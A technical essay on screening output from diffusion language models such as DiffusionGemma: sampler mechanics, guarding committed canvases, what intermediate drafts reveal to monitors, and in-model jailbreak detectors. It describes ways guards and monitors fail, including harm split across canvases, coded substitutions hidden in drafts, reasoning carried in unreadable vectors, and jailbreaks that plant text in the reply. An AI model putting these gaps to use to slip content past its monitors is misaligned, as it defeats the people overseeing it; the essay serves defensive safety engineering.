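The proof holds only if the stream is append-only, meaning that each chunk adds text at the end and leaves earlier text unchanged. A draft on a diffusion canvas breaks this condition, so the filter can miss forbidden patterns or flag text that contains none.

Suppose a filter must block text that contains both "color" and "printer". If one draft is "The color of the room" and the next is "The sound of the printer", a filter that has stored "color" as a stable match blocks the second draft, although "color" is no longer there. If the first draft is instead "The sound of the printer" and the second is "The color of the printer", the text has changed only in the middle, so a filter that examines only the end lets the completed pair through.

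Masked diffusion causes the same problem even when the decoder never changes a filled position. If a blank separates "color" from the next word and the model fills it with "s", the match disappears. "Stable" meant unaffected by text added at the end, and did not cover insertions.

Inception Labs offers a stream of this kind in the "diffusing" mode for Mercury 3. A filter with stored matches would have to discard them and scan each draft from the beginning.

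Faster methods exist in theory. *Dynamic Membership for Regular Languages* (2021) studies how to track whether a text matches a fixed pattern as its letters change one at a time. For one class of patterns, according to *Constant-Time Dynamic Enumeration of Word Infixes in a Regular Language* (2026), each replacement takes constant time after one initial pass over the text. These methods require a text of fixed length, however. A canvas has a fixed number of tokens, but a new token may have more letters than the old one, so engineers would have to define the patterns over tokens instead of letters.

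The effort would hardly be worthwhile for a simple filter. Frost's timings imply that his four rules scan about 20 million characters per second. A canvas of 256 tokens holds roughly 1,000 characters of English, so a complete scan would take about 0.05 ms.

Rescanning each draft, however quickly, can miss a forbidden combination of words split across drafts. If one draft contains "color" and the next replaces it with "printer", neither draft breaks the rule, but a user watching the drafts sees both words. Frost's filter already has this limitation between replies because it starts afresh with each one.

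If the service shows nothing until the model commits a canvas, the visible text grows only at the end, and the theorem applies again with each canvas as one chunk. A canvas is roughly 1,000 characters, which is larger than the 512 characters at which Frost found the full scan faster, so a service could use the simple version without stored matches.

Yu and colleagues designed SentGuard for models that write from left to right, but it could also work on committed text. It was trained on replies cut at punctuation marks, and a canvas can end in the middle of a clause. The service would then have to either hold the fragment until the next canvas completes it or run the guard on a kind of text it was not trained on.

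## DiffusionGemma: screening finished blocks of 256 tokens

DiffusionGemma is a good model for working out how to check diffusion text before release, because Google DeepMind published both its weights and the exact procedure that turns noise into a finished canvas. That procedure determines when a token stops changing, and therefore how early a guard can give a verdict that later changes to the text won't invalidate.

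### How the sampler fills a canvas

The sampler is the part of the decoder that decides which of the network's guesses to keep. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* gives it as a loop:

1. The model encodes the prompt and all committed text and stores the result in a cache. The sampler fills the 256 positions of the canvas with random tokens.
2. For every position, the network computes a probability for each of the 262,144 tokens in the vocabulary. Its inputs are the whole canvas, the cache and its own probabilities from the previous step.
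3. The sampler calculates the entropy at each position, which measures how undecided the network is there. Entropy is 0 when one token has all the probability and about 12.5 when every token in the vocabulary is equally likely.
4. If the canvas meets the stopping rule, the sampler returns the most likely token at every position and the canvas is finished.
5. Otherwise the sampler draws one token per position from the probabilities and accepts those with the lowest entropy, within a budget of 0.1.
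6. It puts a fresh random token in every other position and returns to step 2.

The loop runs at most 48 times. If the canvas hasn't met the stopping rule by then, the sampler returns its best prediction.

The budget works like this. Sort the entropies from lowest to highest, e₁ ≤ e₂ ≤ … ≤ e₂₅₆. The sampler accepts the first k tokens, where k is the largest number for which

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_{k−1} ≤ 0.1.

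Suppose the lowest entropies are 0.01, 0.02, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.30. The first three add up to 0.07, so the sampler accepts the fourth token. The first four add up to 0.12, so it rejects the fifth. Each sum covers only the tokens before the one being considered, so the sampler always accepts at least one. The budget is meant to limit mismatches between tokens that the sampler draws simultaneously and independently. When the network is nearly certain about each token, one choice can depend only slightly on another.

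The stopping rule requires the mean entropy over the canvas to be at most 0.005 and, at the same step, the most likely token at every position to be the same as at the step before. The entropy limit is strict. At a position with exactly that entropy and only two candidate tokens, the more likely token would have a probability of about 99.94%. But the sampler calculates entropy after sharpening the probabilities with a temperature that falls from 0.8 towards 0.4, so the measured entropy understates the uncertainty in the network's original predictions.

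The stopping rule can be met even when the budget covers only a small share of the canvas. If all 256 positions had an entropy of 0.005, the sampler could stop, although the budget would cover only 21 of them. If it ran another step instead, the next draft would contain 235 random tokens. The vLLM team, whose open-source software serves language models, points out that the committed text is the network's clean best prediction, not the noisy canvas passed between steps. A guard must therefore check the prediction.

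DiffusionGemma needs about 12 steps per canvas on average, but the number depends on the task. Without its reasoning mode, the model averaged 7.5 steps on school arithmetic problems and 18.5 on competitive programming. More steps don't guarantee a good canvas. On Sudoku puzzles, the unmodified model averaged 40.65 steps and solved none.

### Revisions before the commit

In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential*, an outside group, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), measured how often DiffusionGemma's sampler withdraws tokens it accepted earlier. They recorded every acceptance in 600 runs, using 120 prompts with five random seeds each. The sampler withdrew an earlier acceptance 4,524 times, and 220 runs had no withdrawals. The average was 7.5 per run but the median was 2, so a minority of unstable runs account for most withdrawals.

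A service can safely send any part of a canvas to the user only when the whole canvas is final. The left end tends to settle first, but not reliably. From the same recordings, Asaria and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a token's position and the step at which the sampler first accepted it, where 1 would mean strict left-to-right order. The correlation was between 0.43 and 0.60 for mathematics, code, factual questions and open-ended requests, and about zero for JSON data.

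At the commit, when a block of 256 tokens is finished, the model runs over the block once more to add it to its cache. This time it uses causal attention, in which each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

### One pass for 256 verdicts

Write c₁, c₂, … for the committed canvases. After the k-th commit, the text so far is

R_k = c₁ c₂ … c_k,

and the finished reply begins with exactly these tokens. R_k is an ordinary prefix, so a guard built for autoregressive text can process it without retraining. (Decoders that start a block before the previous one is final do not give this guarantee.)

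A token-level guard can also score all 256 tokens of a committed canvas in a single pass. Such a guard is causal, meaning that its score for a token depends only on the user's request and the text up to that token. *FreoStream* (2026), a paper on another streaming guard, defines the score in the same way. A single pass therefore gives the same 256 scores as 256 separate passes, apart from rounding. Constitutional Classifiers already score complete replies in a single pass during training.

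DiffusionGemma takes 3.2 times as long to process 256 tokens as the autoregressive Gemma 4 takes to process one. If a guard scaled in the same way, the wait of 0.6 to 2.4 seconds per canvas, calculated from the timings of Kavumba and colleagues, would shrink to about 8 to 30 milliseconds. The ratio is only a rough guide to other models. A typical guard may do better, since it does not have to choose from 262,144 possible tokens at each position or load the many specialised sub-networks that slow DiffusionGemma down.

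Qwen describes its streaming guard as receiving the response token by token, so a service may still have to change the code that calls the guard, though not the guard's weights. The service also has to apply the guard's stopping rule to a list of scores instead of a live stream, and carry the rule's state from one canvas to the next. Qwen3Guard-Stream, for example, flags a reply after two consecutive bad tokens. If those are tokens 256 and 257, a service that restarts its count with each canvas will miss the pair.

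Block-by-block arrival also helps accuracy. Streaming guards commonly refuse harmless text on sensitive subjects and miss some jailbreaks, and *FreoStream* attributes both failures to the lack of future tokens. A safety leaflet, for example, might name two cleaning products, say that they produce a toxic gas together, and then warn readers never to mix them. A per-token guard has to judge the mention of toxic gas before the warning exists. A finished canvas usually includes the warning too, so a guard that classifies whole passages can take it into account. A causal per-token guard still can't use the warning when it scores earlier tokens, because those scores ignore everything to the right. The service could give more weight to the last token's score, but the guard's designers didn't tune it for that use.

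The commit pass may also help guards that use the model's own activations, such as the detector in the ICML paper *PlugGuard*. Engineers training such a detector for DiffusionGemma would not have to choose which denoising steps to take activations from, because the commit pass produces one set of left-to-right activations for each final token.

### Why the guard needs the earlier canvases

A canvas ends at its 256th token, often in the middle of a sentence. The next canvas may open with "and then repeat this with the other one", which is unclear without the text before it. So the guard needs R_k as input, not just c_k.

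Screening each finished block takes a causal guard little compute, because it processes only the 256 new tokens. A guard that classifies whole passages has to reread the reply from the start after each block. For a reply of 1,024 tokens, it would process 256 + 512 + 768 + 1,024 = 2,560 tokens, compared with 1,024 for the causal guard. Rereading after every 32 tokens would take far more, 16,896 tokens. Larger blocks make rereading practical for replies of moderate length, but the total grows with the square of the number of blocks and reaches about 35,000 tokens at 16 blocks.

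DiffusionGemma averaged 4,001 tokens per reply, or 16 canvases, over seven benchmarks in its reasoning mode, in which it writes out its thinking before the answer. Without reasoning, it averaged 829 tokens.

### Harm split across two canvases

A guard that reads the earlier text can recognise harm that builds up over several canvases, but the service can't take back text it has already sent.

Suppose a user asks for a notice from a bank to customers whose cards have stopped working. The first canvas contains a convincing letter with an apology, a paragraph about recent fraud and a reference number. It ends with "To reactivate your card, call the number below and have ready". The second canvas begins "your PIN and the three digits on the back". The letter is a tool for fraud, but this becomes clear only in the second canvas. The table shows three ways to screen the reply, with invented harm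 scores and a threshold of 0.5.

| Arrangement | Score at canvas 1 | Score at canvas 2 | What the user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard reads only the newest canvas | 0.15 | 0.30 | The whole letter |
| Guard reads all text so far | 0.15 | 0.95 | The first 256 tokens |
| Guard reads all text so far, and the service holds each canvas until it has checked the next | 0.15 | 0.95 | Nothing |

On its own, a request to have a PIN ready might come from a page that warns about fraud, so the guard in the top row lets it through. With the letter as context, the guard detects the fraud and blocks the second canvas. By then the user has an almost complete letter and needs to add only one line.

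How much gets out depends on where the decisive evidence falls. Let h be the position of the token at which the guard has enough evidence to flag the reply. A service that checks each canvas before sending it has already released

256 · (⌈h / 256⌉ − 1) tokens,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. A service that streams autoregressive text and sends each token as soon as the guard clears it has released h − 1. If h is 300, the numbers are 256 and 299. If h is 250, they are 0 and 249. At h = 257 both are 256, which is the worst case for the canvas. Block screening therefore never releases more than per-token screening, as long as the guard is equally accurate, and on average it holds back about half a canvas more.

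Holding each canvas until the guard has cleared the next one reduces the leak by up to 256 tokens. But the user waits for two canvases before seeing anything, and the first canvas still leaks if the evidence doesn't appear until the third.

StreamGuard, which forecasts continuations, could in principle flag the letter at the end of the first canvas if more than half of the likely continuations asked for the PIN. It would also stop some legitimate bank notices that begin the same way. StreamGuard was trained on continuations by autoregressive models, which may not continue a letter as DiffusionGemma would.

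The leaked half is often harmless without the rest, because the guard has separately cleared it. But if it is a set of instructions that lacks its last step, the user may be able to supply that step.

Tool calls are an easier case. They are structured commands, such as database queries, that a model writes for another program to run. According to *Block-diffusion models*, the documentation for mistral.rs, another open-source server, a DiffusionGemma tool call can span a block boundary. The receiving program can't run the call until it is complete, so a service can hold it back, wait for the next canvas and have the guard check the whole command before it runs.

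### What serving software sends to the client

Most developers will run DiffusionGemma through existing server software, and its behaviour determines what there is to screen.

| Software | During denoising | When the canvas is finished |
|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Nothing: each step counts as zero tokens | All 256 tokens, with the commit pass |
| SGLang | Nothing | One chunk with the whole canvas |
| mistral.rs | Nothing | One block of 256 tokens |
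| Hugging Face Transformers | Drafts, if the developer chooses a display tool that accepts them | The finished tokens |

vLLM counts the whole canvas as rejected after every denoising step, so the position in the reply doesn't move until the commit. A developer named Solmaz had to patch vLLM to watch the canvas change, which suggests that the standard version does not pass drafts on. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, the developer decides whether drafts are passed on. The library sends finished tokens to an object called a streamer, and if that object has a function for drafts, it also receives every intermediate draft. TextDiffusionStreamer has such a function, so a developer who copies it from the documentation into a public application would release unscreened drafts.

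None of these programs checks the text on its own, and all of them release each canvas as soon as it is finished, so the guard has to sit between the server and the user. vLLM starts on the next canvas right after the commit, which lets the service hold a canvas for the guard while the model continues, much as Yu and colleagues do with sentences. If the guard rejects the canvas, the service has to discard any work on the next one, since the model wrote it with the rejected text as context. The cache for earlier canvases remains valid because later text cannot affect it under causal encoding. The service can cut the cache back to the last approved canvas and have the model try again from there.

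OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* describes sending text first and checking it afterwards as the fast but less safe option in its Guardrails library. This option becomes riskier with such large chunks. With an autoregressive model, a fast guard that runs alongside the stream may stop it after a few tokens. With DiffusionGemma, the user has the whole canvas before the guard has started, so even a perfect guard can only prevent the next canvas.

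The software also lacks some controls that developers use alongside a guard. SGLang rejects requests that set a logit bias, which makes particular tokens more or less likely and can ban a word outright. It also rejects grammars, which force the output into a fixed format. mistral.rs accepts requests for a fixed format but does not enforce it during denoising. A developer who relied on these settings to keep certain words or commands out of a reply would have to check the finished canvas for them.

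Padding and unclosed reasoning sections can both mislead a guard. The text usually ends before the last canvas is full, and everything after the end-of-turn marker is padding, which the service should remove before screening. mistral.rs turns on reasoning mode by default and returns the reasoning and the answer in separate fields. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* reports that the model sometimes fails to close its reasoning section when a prompt includes an image. A server that splits the text at the closing tag could then put the answer in the reasoning field, and a guard that screens only the answer field would have nothing to screen.

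### Google's safety tests and advice

Google evaluated DiffusionGemma's safety without any filter, to measure the model's own behavior. The model card, *diffusiongemma-26B-A4B-it*, describes automated and human tests against policies on child sexual abuse material, dangerous content, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. It reports "minimal policy violations", large improvements over the earlier Gemma 3 models and few unjustified refusals.

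The card gives no numbers for any of this. It also does not compare DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4, the autoregressive model from which Google trained it, so it can't show whether the change to diffusion made the model more or less safe. According to the card, the results hold "across all model sizes", but DiffusionGemma comes in only one size, so some of the passage may come from the card for the wider Gemma 4 family. The main text of the *Technical Report* covers mathematics, coding, general knowledge and agent tasks, but no safety benchmark.

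Google encourages developers to add safeguards that fit their own product policies and uses. Its general guidance for generative AI recommends classifiers that check both inputs and outputs against all of a developer's content policies. Google also offers an open guard model, ShieldGemma, which checks prompts and responses against safety policies and comes in text versions with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. Google's advice on the model card does not mention canvases, drafts or when to check. This omission matters because the weights are public and Google leaves filtering to whoever runs the model. Hugging Face counted about 1.95 million downloads of this version in one month, though many of those will be automated or repeated.

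### No published test of a standard guard on diffusion text

The argument that existing guards can screen committed canvases is based on how the guards and the model work. A search found no published experiment that runs a standard streaming guard on text from a diffusion model, though a company may have run one privately. The closest result was *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), which presents a guard built from a masked diffusion model. The guard classifies text by comparing how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain it. The paper does not show how well ordinary guards work on text written by a diffusion model.

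Guards trained on autoregressive replies may be somewhat less accurate on DiffusionGemma's text. The model occasionally repeats a word in a loop or produces phrases that don't quite fit together, and such mistakes are rare in the guards' training data. The loss of accuracy may be small, since Google trained DiffusionGemma from Gemma 4 and the finished text is mostly fluent.

DiffusionGemma would make the experiment fairly easy to run. The model can also generate text from left to right with the same weights, and its benchmark scores in that mode are mostly between those of the diffusion mode and Gemma 4. Researchers could give the model the same harmful and harmless prompts in both modes, have people label the replies, and run an unmodified Qwen3Guard-Stream on all of them. If the guard missed more harmful replies in the diffusion mode, after accounting for differences in content between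 the two sets, the generation method would be the likely cause.

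## What unfinished drafts show a monitor

A guard that runs only after the commit checks each DiffusionGemma canvas once, when the text is final. By then the network has produced about 12 drafts, one for each pass over the canvas. A guard that checked those drafts might catch harmful text sooner, or detect content that is no longer in the final text. It might also flag words that would have disappeared a step later.

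The best evidence on this comes from *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind, which also built the model. It examines whether people and monitors can follow what the model computes on its way to an answer. A monitor here is a program, usually another language model, that searches a model's output for signs of misuse or misbehaviour. The study did not run a moderation guard on drafts, so its results apply to guards only indirectly.

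### What passes from one step to the next

From one denoising step to the next, DiffusionGemma carries the tokens on the canvas, which anyone can read, and 256 self-conditioning vectors, one for each position. These vectors are long lists of numbers that summarise the network's latest prediction.

Let q_i(v) be the probability that the network gives to token v at position i. Every token also has an embedding E(v), the vector that represents it inside the network. The self-conditioning vector is the average of all the embeddings, weighted by probability:

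s_i = Σ q_i(v) · E(v), summed over all 262,144 tokens v.

At the next step, a small component of the network transforms s_i and adds the result to the embedding of the token on the canvas. Suppose the network gives "midnight" a probability of 0.6 and "dawn" 0.4. The canvas can hold only one token at that position, but the vector carries information about both words. The model can therefore retain several candidates without showing them all in the draft.

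If nobody could read the vectors, the work on a canvas would be one long stretch of hidden computation. Engels and colleagues measure such stretches by their opaque serial depth, the longest chain of operations that runs without passing through something a person can read. For the autoregressive Gemma 4 26B A4B, their upper bound is 21,235 operations. For DiffusionGemma with unreadable vectors and all 48 steps, it is 608,016, or 28.6 times as many. With readable vectors it is 23,571, only 1.1 times as many. (Most canvases stop after 12 to 16 steps, so in ordinary use the larger figure shrinks to about a third.)

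### Reducing the vectors to a few words

To test whether the vectors are readable, Engels and colleagues removed most of the information from them and checked whether the model got worse. One version kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and another kept every token with a probability of at least 0.03. In both, they spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary, which erased the differences among those tokens.

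They made this change at every position and every step, then ran the model on benchmarks in programming, competition mathematics and graduate-level science. Both versions did as well as the unmodified model.

At most 33 tokens can have a probability of 0.03 or more, and far fewer do when the network's prediction is fairly confident. A short list of candidate words for each position, together with the canvas, therefore seems to contain what the model needs for these tasks. But an average score can hide rare exceptions, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether the change hurts the model on particular problems. In those cases, the vectors would carry information that the word lists miss.

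### How close drafts are to the final text

A list of words helps a monitor only if the words are meaningful, so Engels and colleagues ran DiffusionGemma on 800 user prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The model wrote up to four canvases per prompt and used all 48 steps for each.

At every step and position, they collected the likely tokens and compared them with the finished reply. They counted a token as a recognisable guess in any of these cases:

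- It matched the final token at the same position.
- It matched a final token up to ten positions away.
- It was similar in meaning to one of those tokens, which they defined as being among its 50 nearest neighbours in the embeddings of another Gemma 4 model.

With the 0.03 threshold, over 85% of the collected tokens were recognisable guesses even at the first steps. The eight-token version did much worse, particularly at late steps, when the network usually gives one token nearly all the probability and the other seven are more or less arbitrary. Engels and colleagues think these seven may be noise, but they cannot rule out that the tokens carry hidden reasoning. A monitor would do better with the 0.03 threshold.

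The 85% figure is weaker evidence of readability than it looks, because early drafts are full of commas and words like "the", which occur in almost any stretch of 21 tokens. A "the" in the wrong place counts as a match for a nearby token, although it gives a guard no useful information. By contrast, a random token would rarely match, since the 21 positions and their neighbours cover at most about 1,070 tokens, or 0.4% of the vocabulary.

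Google's *Generate DiffusionGemma output with Hugging Face Transformers* prints the drafts of a real run, in which the user asks why the sky is blue. The first canvas goes through twelve drafts. One heading develops like this:

| Draft | The heading as printed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11... is Sunlight Sunlight of of |
| 2 | 1. Sunlight is made of of of colors |
| 3 | 1. Sunlight is is rainbow of colors |
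| 4 to 12 | 1. Sunlight is a rainbow of colors |

Further to the right, the first draft is mostly long runs of commas and "the". The wording keeps changing even after the text becomes fluent. Sunlight "hits" the gas molecules in draft 7 and "strikes" them in draft 8, and the opening word of one sentence changes from "Because" to "Since" in draft 11.

Some of the changes affect the meaning. The third draft of the second canvas contains the words "human eyes are much more sensitive to violet than", which is backwards. The claim is gone from the next draft. Another run on the same page produced the correct claim, that eyes are more sensitive to blue.

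The printed drafts contain none of the random tokens that the sampler puts in rejected positions. The display tool therefore appears to print the network's predictions, which are much easier to read than the noisy canvas.

### How answers change on the canvas

Engels and colleagues also followed individual replies step by step. Most of these examples are single prompts, and the researchers do not know how often each behaviour occurs.

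The model can predict the length of its reply before it has settled the words. When the user asked for an explanation of photosynthesis in two sentences, the network gave near-certain predictions of padding for every position beyond 55 after one step. The finished reply had 50 tokens. If p_i is the probability that position i holds padding, the expected length is

expected length = Σ (1 − p_i), summed over the canvas.

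The researchers varied the number of sentences in the request. The estimated length was already close to the final length after one step and almost exact two steps later. Asaria and colleagues also found that length tends to be determined early. The sampler accepted the padding at the end of the canvas so early that, if they included it, the tokens seemed to settle almost from right to left.

A service could use the estimate to tell early whether a canvas will be the last and how much text the guard will have to check. If the estimate predicts a very short response to a dangerous request, that might indicate the model is refusing, though nobody seems to have tested this.

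Another prompt asked how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer first and the reasoning after it. At step 3, the predictions were a mixture of one-digit and two-digit answers, the most likely two-digit one being 12. At step 4, the top answer was 9. Over the next three steps the model filled in the reasoning, including the square roots of 400 and 800, and the answer at the start changed to 8 with much higher confidence. The correct answer is 8, the squares of 21 to 28. (Counting 400 itself would give 9.)

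DiffusionGemma does not always make such a correction. An early answer and the words around it sometimes become fixed before the reasoning is complete, especially when a correction would shift all the later text by one position.

A word may also appear in several places before the model settles on its position. Engels and colleagues call this token smearing. When asked for a function that checks whether brackets are balanced, the model predicted "bracket" at a cluster of positions in the function's description. Smearing happened less when each word depended directly on the previous one, as in a sequence of numbers that the model had to calculate one by one.

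The square-numbers prompt produced a larger version of this effect. At step 3, the canvas contained a blend of two sentences, one with room for a two-digit answer and the other shifted back by one position. Someone who read the most likely token at each position could have seen pieces of both. The researchers saw such blends only between sentences that differed in spacing. They suspect that the model might also hold two replies with different meanings at once, but they found no convincing example.

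In the case that matters most for a monitor, a draft contained something that the model needed but the final text left out. The prompt asked DiffusionGemma to continue a sequence like the Fibonacci numbers, where each term is the sum of the two before it, and to write "Gold" in place of any 3 in the units digit. In the ordinary Fibonacci sequence, 13 would become "1Gold", but the model would still need 13 to work out that the next number is 21. In successful runs, the model often wrote the 3 first, computed the later terms and only then replaced the 3 with "Gold".

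The replacement sometimes failed, with "gold" becoming the second or third most likely token but never the most likely. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older autoregressive model, could not do the task without writing out its reasoning.

### If a guard read the drafts

The consequences for moderation below are inferences from how existing guards work and from the study by Engels and colleagues, who did not test any of these consequences.

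The most obvious problem is false alarms. The sampler often withdraws tokens it has accepted, so a guard that stops a reply because of a phrase in a draft may stop one that would have been harmless. Suppose a user asks whether two medicines are safe to take together and wants the answer to start with yes or no. A draft may begin with "Yes" and the final text with "No", so a guard that blocked the "Yes" would have withheld a correct warning.

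Repeated checks make this worse. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless drafts, and the service checks all 12 drafts of a canvas. If the errors were independent, the share of harmless canvases with at least one false alarm would be

1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11.4%.

Successive drafts share much of their text, so the errors are not independent, and the real rate of false flags would probably be between 1% and 11.4%. A service could avoid most of the harm from false flags by using a flag on a draft only to prompt a closer look, then basing its decision on the finished canvas. This would sacrifice little safety as long as the service hides the drafts from the user.

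A guard trained on fluent text may also misjudge drafts. According to *Safety Reconstructed*, guard models tend to rely on shortcut features and are sensitive to where the evidence appears in a text. An early draft may contain little more than these features, with a few nouns on the topic among commas and repeated words. At that stage, a warning against mixing two chemicals could look much like instructions for mixing them.

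Repeated words could also defeat rules meant to prevent false alarms. If the network repeats one suspicious word in neighbouring positions, that word alone could satisfy Qwen3Guard-Stream's two-token rule, and the Streaming Content Monitor would count it several times.

When Engels and colleagues asked for a Python function, the model wrote the function's name and outline first, then the main loop, and filled in supporting variables and comments last, even though many of these appear earlier in the code. A guard that read the unfinished draft would have the working part of the program without the comments that explain its purpose. This could give early warning of a harmful program, but the draft could also lack the context that makes a security exercise acceptable.

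The reason to read drafts is that they can contain content the final text hides. Usually this content does not matter for moderation, because a harmful phrase that disappears before release reaches nobody. But a user might ask for a poison recipe with every ingredient replaced by the name of a fruit. If the model handled this request as it handled "Gold", the real names might appear in the drafts and only the fruit names in the reply. A guard that reads only the reply could miss the trick, but drafts are not the only way to catch it, since a guard that also reads the prompt could find the replacement rule.

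The guard might need more than the most likely token at each position, because in the failed "Gold" runs the important word stayed in second or third place. There may also be few drafts to read. Asaria and colleagues counted an average of 3.3 rounds of acceptance per reply for short factual questions and 17.1 for open-ended requests.

### Monitors that read only the final text

Engels and colleagues also tested how much a monitor can learn from DiffusionGemma's written reasoning and answer, without any drafts. They ran both DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 on a set of tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025.

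In many of the tests, the tester changes something in the prompt and checks whether the monitor detects the effect. For example, the tester adds a hint to a multiple-choice question, sees whether the model's answer changes, and then asks the monitor to infer from the output that the hint played a part. Other tests use problems that a model can solve only with a particular theorem, and the monitor has to find evidence that the model used it.

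The score, G-mean², is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% would score 0.72. DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 had similar scores, so drafts were not needed to reach the usual level of monitoring on these tasks.

The comparison covers only six of the twelve datasets in the public test set. Five dropped out because at least one of the models did not react enough to the change in the prompt. The other excluded dataset, which tests whether a model lies about reading a chart that the testers have removed, dropped out because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. The remaining six involve science and mathematics questions and a test of whether a model gives in to a user's opinion, and none tests whether a monitor can recognise harmful content.

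The replies in these tests also spanned many canvases, so the reasoning had to pass through committed text. Many ordinary chat replies fit in one canvas, which gives the model more room to calculate without leaving a trace in the final text. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that monitors might do worse on such replies and say they have not measured it.

However, the comparison may slightly understate how well monitors can follow DiffusionGemma. It wrote less reasoning than Gemma 4 on all the tests, and longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor. The researchers could not make the two models' reasoning equally long.

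They also caution that later models may be harder to interpret. The formula for the self-conditioning vectors pushes them towards the embeddings of actual words, which probably helps keep them readable. A model with a different design, a larger canvas or a lot of training that rewards only the final result might use its vectors in ways that nobody can translate into words. Even for DiffusionGemma, they write that the argument for calling the drafts interpretable "is not airtight".

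Whether drafts would improve monitoring is an open problem. One proposal is to give a monitor the most likely intermediate tokens, perhaps without duplicates and words close to the final text, which might make diffusion models easier to monitor than autoregressive ones. But the monitor would have much more text to process. Twelve drafts of a 256-token canvas come to 3,072 tokens, before adding any second or third choices.

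According to Hugging Face's documentation, the final output's field for the network's raw scores is unused, so an engineer who wants the probabilities would have to intercept them inside the sampler, as Asaria and colleagues did.

The final text is the natural place to start moderating, because it is all the user receives if the service hides the drafts. Drafts might help detect coded replies or give the service an early warning, but that would probably require detectors built for drafts.

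### Live drafts on the user's screen

A service that displays drafts loses this advantage. Inception offers such a display for Mercury 3, called "diffusing" mode, which a developer turns on with one parameter.

Inception has let users receive draft text since its first public interface. In *Introducing the Inception API*, Birnbaum described this as a way to visualise diffusion and said that Inception does not bill for the noisy tokens. A bill therefore does not show how much draft text a user received.

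Drafts count as released text because they leave the server before the user's browser or app overwrites them. Users can record the screen, save the network traffic or change the program so that it keeps every version. Inception's own sample code in Python and TypeScript already prints each draft below the last, so the whole history stays visible, though its web example replaces the old draft with the new one.

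An application could also expose drafts by accident. The drafts arrive in the same "delta" field as ordinary streamed text, which most applications add to the end of the reply. An application not written for this mode could show all the drafts one after another, or pass them to another program as one answer.

Someone who watched the square-numbers reply above would have seen 9 before 8. If the model had written the name of a poison and then replaced it with the name of a fruit, they would have seen the poison's name.

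To show live drafts safely, a service would have to check each one before sending it, using a guard that can judge half-finished text. Delaying the drafts until the final canvas has passed the guard would not be enough, because a harmful draft can precede an approved canvas. A simpler solution is to leave live drafts off in public applications. If the visual effect matters, the application can imitate it by scrambling the approved text and gradually restoring it, which releases nothing that the guard has not checked.

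## Safety checks that run between denoising steps

Text classifiers struggle with half-written drafts, so several research groups have built detectors that use the network's internal values instead. Most use the activations (also called hidden states) at each position, and one uses the probability of a single token. The network already computes these values at every denoising step, so reading them takes far less computation than running a separate guard. Only someone who runs the model can access them, so customers of a commercial service such as Mercury 3 can't use these detectors.

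The groups test their detectors mainly against jailbreaks. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful reply, usually as judged by another language model.

### The opening of a reply steers the rest

Li, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *DiffuGuard*, measured how much the first tokens of a reply affect the rest. When they filled the first few positions of LLaDA's replies to openly malicious requests with words of agreement, the attack success rate rose by 76.9 percentage points. Forcing the first position to be "Sorry" lowered the rate for jailbreak prompts by 24.3 points.

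In separate runs of 64 steps, Li and colleagues put "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32. More attacks failed the earlier they inserted it, and an early insertion lowered the success rate by about 22.6 points more than one in the middle of the run. A basic masked decoder keeps the tokens it fills first and uses them as context for every later step. DiffusionGemma can withdraw an accepted token, which may weaken this effect, but the researchers tested only masked models.

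Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, found a related weakness in LLaDA's safety training. They started with 150 harmful prompts and harmful answers that the base model, which has no safety training, had written. They filled in these answers token by token and compared the safety-trained model's prediction for each token with the base model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p_trained(v) · log(p_trained(v) / p_base(v)), summed over all tokens v.

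D is 0 when the safety-trained model and the base model make the same prediction. It was high for the first few tokens and then dropped quickly, whether the researchers filled in the answer from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. Once some harmful text is on the canvas, the safety-trained model continues it much as the base model would. Some jailbreaks exploit this by planting fixed text in the reply area before generation starts.

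Both findings suggest that a correction achieves most in the first steps, but they do not show that a detector can recognise a harmful reply that early. At step 1 a masked canvas is blank, so everything the network computes depends on the prompt and any text an attacker has planted. A detector that reads only step 1 is therefore a kind of prompt classifier, although it can use what the model computes from the prompt. In a uniform model the canvas starts with random tokens instead, but these contain no information about the reply.

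### Detectors that read only the first step

Jeung and colleagues trained the model itself to flag harmful text. They took harmful replies, blanked out a random share of the tokens and trained the model to fill every blank with the end token, which normally marks the end of a reply. With safe replies, they trained it to restore the original words. The share of blanks varied from almost none to all, so the training covered both early and late drafts. After training, the probability of the end token rises wherever the text around a blank is harmful.

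For the early stop, the service checks the end token's probability at the leftmost blank position in the first step. If that probability exceeds a threshold, the model stops without writing anything. The service checks the leftmost position because a short harmless reply such as "okay" also has end tokens, but further to the right. DiffusionGemma would raise the same problem, since it can predict padding for most of a canvas after a single step.

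The researchers tested the early stop on LLaDA-1.5 with 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, a public test set. With a threshold of 0.9, refusals were 6 times faster, and the model wrongly refused 1.6% of a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. With a threshold of 0.8, refusals were 19.3 times faster and wrongful refusals rose modestly.

A sixfold speed-up cuts the time spent on refusals by about 83%, and a 19.3-fold speed-up cuts it by about 95%. Ordinary replies don't get any faster. DiffusionGemma could speed up a refusal that fits in one canvas by at most about 12 times, not 19.3, because an average canvas takes only 12 steps and the first one has to run. The AdvBench requests are explicit, and a disguised request would be harder to recognise at step 1.

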